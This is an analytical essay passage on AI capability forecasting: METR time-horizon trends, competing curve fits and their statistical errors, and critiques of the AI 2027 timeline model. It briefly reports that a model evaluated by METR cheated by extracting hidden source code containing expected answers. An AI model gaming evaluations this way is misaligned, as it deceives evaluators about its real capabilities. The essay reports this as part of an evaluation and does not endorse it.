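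The same calculation for March gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. By this rough measure, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. Naam's claim of slow growth therefore seems to depend heavily on the choice of 80%. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, especially for estimating the 80% horizon, which lies far below both. But they are enough to show that the horizon inside OpenAI and its growth rate both depend on the success rate chosen.

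Several differences between the two kinds of data could widen the gap even if the benchmark is sound. One is that the time a task takes depends on how well the person doing it knows the work. METR's contract engineers start each task without context, like a new hire, and METR thinks its times probably overstate what a professional familiar with the work would need. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher one hour might take METR's engineers several.

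OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise more slowly than ability does. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could also easily move the average.

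Another objection to the essay, which Naam lists, is that some real assignments may be impossible for any agent working alone, for instance because it lacks a password or needs a colleague's decision. Suppose 15% of assignments are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β = 0.6, as in the earlier example, that cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Kwa similarly points out that if 2% of METR's own tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

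A critic could also reply that Anthropic's models are far ahead, and Naam has little data to answer with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal company evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

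Naam is right that, in practice, nobody should read a 12-hour horizon as permission to hand over 12-hour jobs. Kwa agrees, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But a system can be unreliable and still complete some long tasks. In September, two months before the report that Naam uses, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that completes some three-day tasks but fails one in five 15-minute tasks is very useful to someone who can check its work, but much less useful otherwise.

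### Tasks that need judgment

Developers train their models heavily on problems that a program can score, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. METR's original tasks are of this kind. Kwa concedes that it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating real-world performance, since a test that a program can score can also serve as training material. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran its checks. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its own finding of faster progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

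METR's November update added more open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

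The models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated the best performance as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", though evidently a design can pass the bar and still be of no use to METR. The improvement is clear, but two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time does not show whether judgment will keep up with coding, so a forecaster who wants to date the automation of AI research must assume that it will or guess how far it will lag.

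## Three curve fits to AI data and their errors

METR publishes its time horizons as a short list of models, dates and numbers, so fitting a curve to them is easy. Two fits made about six months apart led to opposite conclusions. A blogger found a curve that went to infinity, and a team of academics found one that had already begun to level off. A third forecaster used five other data series instead and looked for a pole, which is a point where the fitted curve becomes infinite.

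### Hyperbolas with poles in 2025 and 2026

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a blogger who writes as Valentin2026 fitted hyperbolas to the time horizons, using H = A/(t1 − t)^q with q fixed at each whole number from 1 to 5. Valentin2026 borrowed the idea from physics, where some quantities go to infinity as a material approaches a change of state, following a power law whose exponent is usually close to 1, and suggested that the time horizon might do the same before a technological singularity.

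| q | Pole | Time from a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | about a month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | about a year |

An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would mean that an AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. According to Valentin2026, this implies only that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can. So these were real forecasts, and the first three predicted dates have passed.

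Claude Opus 4.5, released a few weeks after the first pole, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *47 – David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The third pole fell two days after the date on which von Foerster's formula made the human population infinite, a coincidence that Valentin2026 noted. Five days later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update. By then, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The curve with q = 3 had predicted a horizon of a working month by late July.

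The outcome after the second pole is less clear. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, or more than 270 hours. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Such a large gap is possible because METR's formula for the 50% horizon, 2^(α/β), grows without limit as β approaches zero. An AI with α = 4 and β = 0.4 succeeds on 51% of 16-hour tasks and has a horizon of 17 hours. If β falls to 0.3, it succeeds on 74% of those tasks, and its horizon becomes 172 hours. At β = 0, success no longer depends on task length and the horizon is infinite, even if the longest task in the test takes only 30 hours. A forecaster waiting for a pole could therefore see one merely because the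 test had no tasks left that were hard for the AI.

### The exponential refitted

Valentin2026 preferred hyperbolas because they seemed to fit better. The post gave a total squared error of 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for an exponential. A reader, gjm, found that the code fitted the hyperbola in raw units and the exponential in logarithms, then measured both errors in raw units. The exponential had therefore not been fitted to minimize the error used to compare the curves. gjm refitted the hyperbola in logarithms and the exponential in raw units.

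| Curve | Error when fitted in raw units | Error when fitted in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola | 0.21 (q = 2) | about 6.9 |

The exponential fits better in both columns. Valentin2026 had compared the hyperbola's 0.21 with the exponential's 1.29, and acknowledged the mistake when gjm pointed it out. The correction is now at the top of the original post. gjm could find the error only because Valentin2026 had published the code and data, which many forecasters don't do.

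METR had already tried a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better.

In the original post, Valentin2026 also reported that the error kept falling as q increased, all the way to q = 40. We would expect this if the data were exponential, because a hyperbola with a large q is almost an exponential.

The pole dates show the same thing. A hyperbola with a present growth rate of k has its pole q/k years away, so adding 1 to q should delay the pole by about 1/k years. gjm's exponential grows at k = 1.84 per year, so the expected delay is 198 days. The actual gaps between the five poles are 181, 193, 195 and 196 days, approaching 198. If the pattern continues, the pole for q = 40 falls around 2046.

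The data thus favoured a pole two decades away, and Valentin2026 got one in 2026 by capping q at 3. It based the cap partly on the physical analogy and partly on the assumption that the pole should come within a few months of the one-month horizon, since an AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability should be able to do any cognitive task. Valentin2026 credited that idea to the METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that it was not what he had meant. The choice of 3 therefore had little support, and each step up or down moved the date by half a year.

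gjm did not conclude that growth would stay exponential. A double exponential, which grows much faster in future, looked almost identical on the existing data, and so did a sigmoid, which grows much more slowly. gjm thought an exponential was a decent way to extrapolate over short periods and advised extreme caution beyond that.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

In February 2026 a University of Pennsylvania paper, now titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), argued that growth was already slowing. It fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 models and put the inflection point in June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These errors must be in squared minutes, since the horizons were only a few hours long, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes.

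The sigmoid's apparently decisive win has the same flaw as the hyperbola's. METR fitted its exponential in logarithms, while Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted their sigmoid by minimizing squared error in raw units. They acknowledge this in their limitations section and call the comparison unfair. They add that their models have more parameters and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

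Measuring error in raw units also obscures the sigmoid's largest proportional errors. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate is k(1 − H/L), where H is the time horizon and L is its upper limit. This rate falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. But the growth of METR's horizons sped up, with doubling times shortening in 2024 and again in 2025. A sigmoid can fit these data only with large proportional errors on the early models.

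Suppose a logistic has a ceiling of 210 minutes, passes through 60 minutes in late February 2025 and reaches its inflection in mid-June. It gives about 12 seconds for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. If GPT-4's true horizon was 5 minutes, the curve is too low by a factor of 25, but the squared error is only 23. A ten-minute error on a recent model might be less than 10% of its horizon, but the squared error is 100, about four times as large.

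The evidence for a slowdown therefore came from the handful of models released after June 2025. That is very little data for locating an inflection point, and locating a ceiling requires even more.

### Two waves of progress

Ge, Bastani and Bastani also had a second model with more theory behind it. They split AI capability into what a base model can do and what reasoning adds, gave each its own S-curve, and multiplied the two. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Progress would look fast between those dates because growth in reasoning had taken over from growth in base capability.

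Their theorem generalizes this to k technologies, with inflection points a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each factor grows almost exponentially long before its inflection, so the product does too. When a technology matures, it stops contributing to growth, which slows by a step. Once the last technology has passed its inflection, each factor is at least one half and all but the last few are close to 1. The proof shows that, for well-spaced technologies, the product is then between 1/4 and 1, so capability can at most quadruple after that point.

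This is a reasonable account of how a series of separate inventions can look like a steady exponential. But the model produces a plateau because it fixes the number of inventions in advance. Ge, Bastani and Bastani say that their model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and that deciding whether to expect one takes knowledge of the field. They also assume that capabilities multiply, which they say still needs substantial work to validate. If capabilities added up instead, one maturing technology would not hold back the others in the same way.

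The two-wave model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, so it could not have failed as early as the single sigmoid's did.

### What later models did

A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection. *tdko's shortform* gives METR's estimates on either side of June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Doubling these implies a ceiling of between three and four hours for the single sigmoid.

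Claude Opus 4.5 was above that ceiling when the paper appeared. METR had added it to the chart on 19 December 2025, but the paper's 15 models evidently did not include it. A mean squared error of 27 across those models means the curve was off by at most about 20 minutes for any one of them, and it would have been off by at least half an hour for Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Cotra warned against taking its 12-hour estimate literally, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the plateau.

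The table extends each curve to 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update. The hyperbolas and gjm's exponential used data up to GPT-5.

| Curve | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid, inflection in June 2025 | under 4 hours |
| Exponential from GPT-5, doubling every 7 months | about 10 hours |
| gjm's exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 24 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 5 | about 120 hours |
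| Hyperbola, q = 4 | about 330 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 1, 2 or 3 | already infinite |

METR's working week is about 40 hours. gjm's exponential came closest but was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is within the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times. That allowance gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, and the sigmoid, the listed hyperbolas and the seven-month exponential all fall outside it. The comparison is approximate because METR also changed its tasks between the two dates.

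This test rules out every hyperbola in the table, but not hyperbolic growth in general. As q rises above 5, the hyperbola's value falls continuously from 120 hours toward the exponential's value of about 24 hours, so some q above 5 would have given exactly 40 hours. That hyperbola's pole would be later than December 2027.

The two-wave model has been tested for less time. It predicted a plateau from about July 2026, but in November METR was still reporting a doubling time of 3.6 months, with no slowdown. The evidence so far is against the prediction, but it covers only a few months and the few AI models released in that time.

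### Alexander's reply

In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander uses the sigmoid paper as his main example of forecasters predicting too early that a trend would level off. He lists it before official projections of solar power and of falling birth rates. He also reproduces a chart by a commenter called Tenobrus, which marks the first model released after the paper's analysis and shows how quickly the fitted curve went wrong.

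Alexander agrees that all exponential growth eventually stops, but says this gives no reason to expect it to stop just when someone happens to be analysing it. He argues that anyone who predicts that AI will level off before some worrying point should either model what drives progress, including data centre construction and better algorithms, or accept a default based on how long the trend has already lasted.

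A list of premature sigmoid predictions is weak evidence about how often such predictions are wrong, because Alexander chose its entries for being wrong. A prediction in 1965 that population growth would soon slow would have been right. The specific criticism of the paper is much stronger, because later models exceeded the curve.

The two sides disagree less about the underlying theory than their tone suggests. Alexander's example of a real plateau is the airspeed record, which rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, each reaching its limit before a better engine replaced it. The theorem describes the same pattern as a stack of sigmoids. In both accounts, growth continues as long as new technologies arrive, and the disagreement is over whether to assume that another will. For AI, Ge, Bastani and Bastani assumed that none would follow reasoning, and their only evidence was the horizons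 they were fitting.

They do not seem to have answered Alexander directly. The version accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title than the original and still says that the inflection point has passed. It also calls, reasonably, for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and the seven-month trend they criticized did turn out to be wrong, but growth was faster than that trend, not slower as they had argued.

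### A Tuesday in 2034

The third fit was partly a joke. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), the blogger Cam Pedersen announced a date in 2034 for the singularity, specified to the millisecond, with a running countdown. His statistics are more careful than the presentation suggests, and they show a problem that more serious forecasts can also have.

Pedersen collected five series: scores on the MMLU exam, tokens per dollar, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour published in the preceding twelve months. He fitted a hyperbola to each, y = k/(ts − t) + c, where ts is the pole and each series has its own k and c.

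His first idea was to find the one pole that best suited all five, but the best pole was always the latest date that the computer was allowed to try. To see why, let u be the time since the middle of the data and D the distance from there to the pole. The hyperbola can then be written as a series:

k/(D − u) = k/D + (k/D²)·u + (k/D³)·u² + …

If k = mD², the slope is fixed at m. The curvature term becomes (m/D)·u², which shrinks as the pole moves away, and c cancels the constant term. A hyperbola with a very distant pole is therefore almost a straight line. If the data are straight, moving the pole further away always improves the fit.

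An invented series that rises by exactly 10 points a year from 2021 to 2025 shows the effect. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Pole | Best R² |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.940 |
| 2033 | 0.986 |
| 2043 | 0.996 |
| 2123 | 0.9999 |

The program will return the last year in its search range, whether that is 2043 or 2123. A series that is levelling off, as MMLU scores did near their maximum, has the same problem. A rising hyperbola can only bend upwards, so the closest it can get to such a series is a straight line. Anyone who fits a pole should check whether changing the search range changes the answer.

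Pedersen did check, and changed his method. He looked for series whose R² peaked at a finite date and then declined, and found only one, the count of papers. Removing that series moved the fitted date to the edge of the search range, while removing any other left it unchanged. When he later corrected three MMLU scores that a reader had found to be wrong, the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

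### What the peak and the interval leave out

A peak in R² shows that a series bends upwards, but not that it is approaching a pole. Pedersen compared each hyperbola only with other hyperbolas and, in effect, with a straight line. His test would also assign a pole to an exponential, which bends upwards but has none.

Matching how the two curves bend at the middle of the data gives the approximate date of that false pole. At that point, the ratio of the second derivative to the first is 2/D for a hyperbola whose pole is a time D away, and g for an exponential with growth rate g. These are equal when D = 2/g, or about 2.9 doubling times. A hyperbola fitted to a count of papers that doubled every three years would therefore have a pole almost nine years after the middle of the data. The paper count may be growing faster than exponentially, but the peak alone can't show that.

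Noise can also produce a peak. A straight series with random errors has about an even chance of bending slightly upwards, which is enough to give it a finite best pole. Copilot had only two data points, which a hyperbola can fit perfectly wherever its pole is, so only the other four series could have peaked. If all four were straight with independent errors, at least one would have a peak 94% of the time. Pedersen describes the peak in the paper count as clear and unambiguous, so exponential growth is a more likely explanation for it than noise.

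He calculated a 95% interval by profile likelihood, moving the pole earlier and later, refitting k and c each time, and keeping every date at which the fit was not significantly worse than the best one. The method is sound, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in the pole of one hyperbola fitted to one series. It doesn't account for his choice of a hyperbola over an exponential, which has no pole, or for his fixing the exponent at 1. It also doesn't account for his picking this series because it had a pole, after four others had none. An interval that allowed for the possibility of no pole would have no upper limit.

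Overlapping data may narrow it further. Each value counts the papers from the preceding twelve months, so values less than a year apart share papers, and their errors are not independent.

The largest omission is whether the count measures anything about AI. Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper gave "emergent" a specific meaning in machine learning, and some of the later growth probably reflects researchers adopting the word or arguing about it. Pedersen recognizes this and concludes that the pole describes human attention, while the machines improve at a constant rate. The claim about a constant rate doesn't follow. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential improvement, and MMLU scores cannot keep accelerating as they approach their maximum of 100%.

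### Where the dates came from

The mismatch of units favours whichever curve the analyst fitted in the units used for scoring. It helped a hyperbola in one case and a sigmoid in the other, so it has no consistent bias towards explosion or plateau. It is also the easiest of the errors to fix. gjm only had to refit the exponential with the function Valentin2026 had used for the hyperbola, and the ranking reversed.

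The dates would have been unreliable even with the units fixed. Valentin2026's error was still falling when q reached its limit of 3, so that limit determined the pole, much as the edge of the search range did in Pedersen's first attempt. Pedersen noticed his boundary because the computer kept returning it. A limit justified by an analogy is harder to spot, and Valentin2026 reported the falling error without treating it as a warning. The sigmoid's inflection depended on a few recent models rather than on a boundary, and adding Opus 4.5 alone would have undermined it.

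Backtests like Epoch AI's avoid part of this problem because they test every curve the same way and give extra parameters no automatic advantage. A backtest would not have helped Pedersen much, because a curve can predict next year's count of papers very well without providing any information about when AI will transform the world.

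## The accelerating curve in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. Its statistical model of when AI would master coding gave almost half its weight to a curve on which the time horizon doubles faster and faster until it is infinite. Valentin2026 and Pedersen chose their curves mainly for how well they fitted past data, but *AI 2027* used this one mainly because of an argument about what very capable AI would be like.

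### The April 2025 model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) try to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers. Each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of AI 2027's two methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It uses the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its median doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and faster recent trends.

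The two forecasters disagreed widely about the target horizon. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years, counting 2,000 working hours to the year. Lifland thought real coding work required a horizon of about six months, but he set a much longer target on METR's scale because he expected METR's tidier tasks to overstate an AI's ability. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

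Lifland and Jurkovic then considered three ways the doubling time might change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even in the constant, or "exponential", case, each doubling took less calendar time than the last.

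Thousands of simulations with different values gave Lifland a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast, which also took into account the second method and factors that neither method included, had a median of 2030.

### What a 10% reduction does

If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The total time for n doublings is:

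T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T(1 − 0.9^n)

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T, so the horizon reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time. Solving for n and substituting it into H0·2^n gives the horizon at time t:

H = H0·(1 − t/(10T))^(−q), where q = ln 2/(−ln 0.9) ≈ 6.6

This is a hyperbola from the same family that Valentin2026 fitted to METR's data, but its q is larger than the five in that table.

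The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Target | Human working time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 hours | 12 months | 11 months |
| One work-year | 2,000 hours | 25 months | 19 months |
| Ten work-years | 20,000 hours | 37 months | 24 months |
| A thousand work-years | 2 million hours | 61 months | 30 months |
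| Infinite | | never | 36 months |

The choice of curve moves the forecast date of the first milestone by only a month, but it moves the dates of later milestones far more, and nobody can check those for years.

The accelerating curve also makes the model's vaguest input, the target horizon, seem unimportant. Lifland's range for the target runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of about 14,000. With the April 2025 inputs and no help from AI in research, the arrival dates for that range span 62 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 13 months on the accelerating curve. A forecaster with almost no idea what horizon is needed can therefore still get a fairly precise date, and that precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

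### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal pointed out that the date of the pole does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds 36 doublings, which would take 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each but take only eight months on the accelerating curve.

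Lifland and his colleagues replied that nobody should change only the starting horizon. In their view, doublings get easier because the AI has a longer horizon, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. This is a fair answer. If each of those 36 earlier doublings took longer than the next by the same ratio, the first would take about 16 years and the pole would be 163 years away. But the pole's date still depends entirely on today's doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink. The forecasters had chosen today's doubling time by judgment, and titotal could find no explanation for the 10% rate of shrinkage.

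titotal also objected that every simulation used exactly 15 minutes and exactly 10%. Fixing the starting horizon did little harm, since halving or doubling it moves the dates by less than five months. Fixing the shrinkage mattered much more. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pole comes after 90 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 45 months if it is 10% shorter, and 30 months if it is 15% shorter. Lifland added uncertainty about this number in a revision dated May 2025. The revision also let acceleration begin at longer horizons instead of only at the start, and gave it a roughly 90% chance of beginning eventually.

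Another test, running the model backwards and comparing it with the past, exposed an error in how it represented AI's help with research. In the model, AI already made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The values in between grew by a constant factor at each step, so the halfway value was 3.06. Before 2025 the same rule gave values below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down.

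Lifland had meant to apply the rule to the *gain* from AI, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier, which is 1 plus the gain, is then 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. With Lifland's median settings, the original formula cuts the wait for a superhuman coder by about 48%, and the corrected one cuts it by about 35%. The forecasters estimate that this correction alone moved the median by nine months.

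The correction also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The forecasters called this partly luck, because they had not compared the model with past data before publishing it. Simply running the model backward would have caught the bug.

A better fit to past data would not have narrowed the forecast much. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. In one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last. In the other, growth kept speeding up but never became infinite. The fits were almost indistinguishable, yet by 2030 the first predicted an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* later found the same problem with a more elaborate statistical model.

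The forecasters preferred their second method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They fitted a sigmoid to the best scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but had to guess the curve's ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores were already near their maximum, which titotal did not believe either. For the simulations, each forecaster entered a range based on both the fit and their own judgment, not the fitted dates themselves, so the sigmoid contributed less evidence than a reader might assume.

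titotal found a similar problem with the graph that the forecasters had used to publicize the scenario. Its caption gave a shrinkage of 15%, and the curve had not come from the simulations at all. Some of the forecasters had nevertheless cited new models that landed near it as weak support for their prediction. They later found a coding error in the curve as well. It was higher than the model's typical path for 2025, so a comparison with the real path would actually have looked better for them, but readers had no way of knowing that.

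Together, the corrections and improvements moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Better accounting for diminishing returns in software research caused the largest single shift, 13 months. The new median was still well within the original 80% interval, which ran to 2039. That interval was wider than in most trend forecasts because the model mixed several curves. The median was much less reliable than the interval, since ordinary corrections could move it by more than two years.

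### Two arguments for acceleration

The forecasters conceded that the data were weak evidence for acceleration and defended it mainly with conceptual arguments. The first concerns an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. If it succeeds often enough at tasks of each length, its time horizon is infinite. If developers can build it with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point. An exponential never does this, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

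Kwa, writing for METR (2026), calls this a good argument but warns that the forecasters' model is highly sensitive to how growth accelerates, and that there is little data on this. The argument also does not establish when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people on tasks of every length.

The horizon also might not become infinite. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, points out that any practical system sometimes fails. If an AI succeeds at 99% of tasks that take a person a million years, it would complete ten in a row about 90% of the time and 69 in a row about half the time. A single 69-million-year project is probably no easier than 69 separate million-year tasks, so the AI's 50% horizon would be finite, though extremely long.

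Lifland called this the main argument against a pole, but he found it hard to believe that an AI near the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some length. He also thought that reaching an extremely long finite horizon might still require acceleration. At the current pace it would not, because an ordinary exponential that starts at 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches a million work-years in about eight years.

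The second argument is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills for a month-long project may need few new ones for a year-long project. The forecasters suggested that going from one week to one year might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so a 10% reduction with each doubling matches that guess.

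titotal doubts the guess, because programmers can find many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, and language models rely heavily on such data. Hilton adds that combining ten enormous sub-projects into one is extra work, and that nobody expects a chess program to find progress easier at 3,400 rating points than at 2,400. Lifland answers that a chess program at 3,400 is already far better than any human and may be close to the limit of the game, whereas the time horizon measures progress towards human ability.

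This disagreement rests mostly on intuition, because nobody has measured how much harder a year-long project is for an AI than a month-long one. Lifland guesses from coding experience that substantial acceleration should begin when horizons are between weeks and months, which is later than his formula assumes.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that acceleration has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check. An AI that can test its own work can keep finding and fixing mistakes, so its chance of success need not fall as tasks get longer. This narrower claim is more convincing because it explains how AIs can recover from mistakes. It offers much less support for acceleration on other work, where Redwood Research says AIs often show poor judgment and have trouble recognizing their mistakes.

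### Hilton's case against extrapolating the acceleration

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Hilton argued that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on an accelerating curve fitted to METR's measurements. Hilton still thought growth was fairly likely to accelerate once AI sped up AI research, but saw almost no information about that in the existing data.

The simpler explanation for the recent steepening is that developers had just begun to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. They used little computing power for this at first, so they could increase it very quickly. Once reinforcement learning cost as much as older kinds of training, its computing power could grow no faster than theirs, and progress should return to something like the five-year trend. Another new technique might cause another burst, but the shape of the current one is not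 evidence of how often bursts occur.

Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. A task that takes twice as long gives an AI feedback half as often, so training an AI to do it should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the horizon should too.

Hilton suggested forecasting with an exponential that has wide error bars on its slope and is fitted to a period as long as the forecast. A one-year forecast would use data from the past year, and a five-year forecast would use the past five. The rule is sensible because it can follow a real change of pace in the near term without assuming that the pace will keep changing.

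Lifland agreed with most of this. His 45% came from the conceptual arguments rather than a fit, so it does not directly contradict Hilton's 5%. They disagree about how much weight those arguments deserve when the data cannot test them.

### Later models and forecasts

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the original methods. It ties the time horizon to "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) rather than directly to the calendar, so a slowdown in the supply of chips or researchers slows the horizon's growth. It kept the shrinking doublings, but the median reduction is 8% each instead of 10%.

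With Lifland's settings, the median for a superhuman coder moved to 2032, five years later than in the original forecast. Very little of the delay came from new measurements. About two years came from assuming less help from AI before full automation, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from including the computing power experiments need. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates, including about seven months from slower-than-expected growth in the 80% horizon.

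The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried a pure exponential in the new model, the date for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, moved five years later, to 2034. A pure exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. Uncertainty about the current slope therefore shifted the date by four years, nearly as much as the dispute over acceleration.

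AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project no longer relied mainly on the time horizon. It explained that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that disagreement about acceleration could produce vastly different dates. It introduced two other proxies, AI company revenue and "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies), and gave uplift the most weight.

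The simplest version of the uplift model assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. An uplift of 20 is easier to interpret as a target than a horizon of one month or ten years. Current uplift is harder to measure, and whether it is as high as 2 is a separate dispute. If it were 1.2, the gain would start at 0.2 and the wait would be 33 months.

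Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident. Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%, partly to allow for unknown errors in the model.

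The 2026 forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a late arrival will not show that the forecasts were wrong. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer as statements about technology, but harder to score.

### How the curves compare with late 2026

In mid-2026, the forecasters estimated that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. That estimate covers many kinds of prediction. For a narrower check, the table gives the 80% horizons that result from running the original time-horizon model from 1 April 2025 to METR's update on 20 November 2026, using Lifland's median settings.

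| Help from AI in research | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| Corrected formula | 7 hours | 33 hours |
| Original formula | 11 hours | about 2,000 hours |

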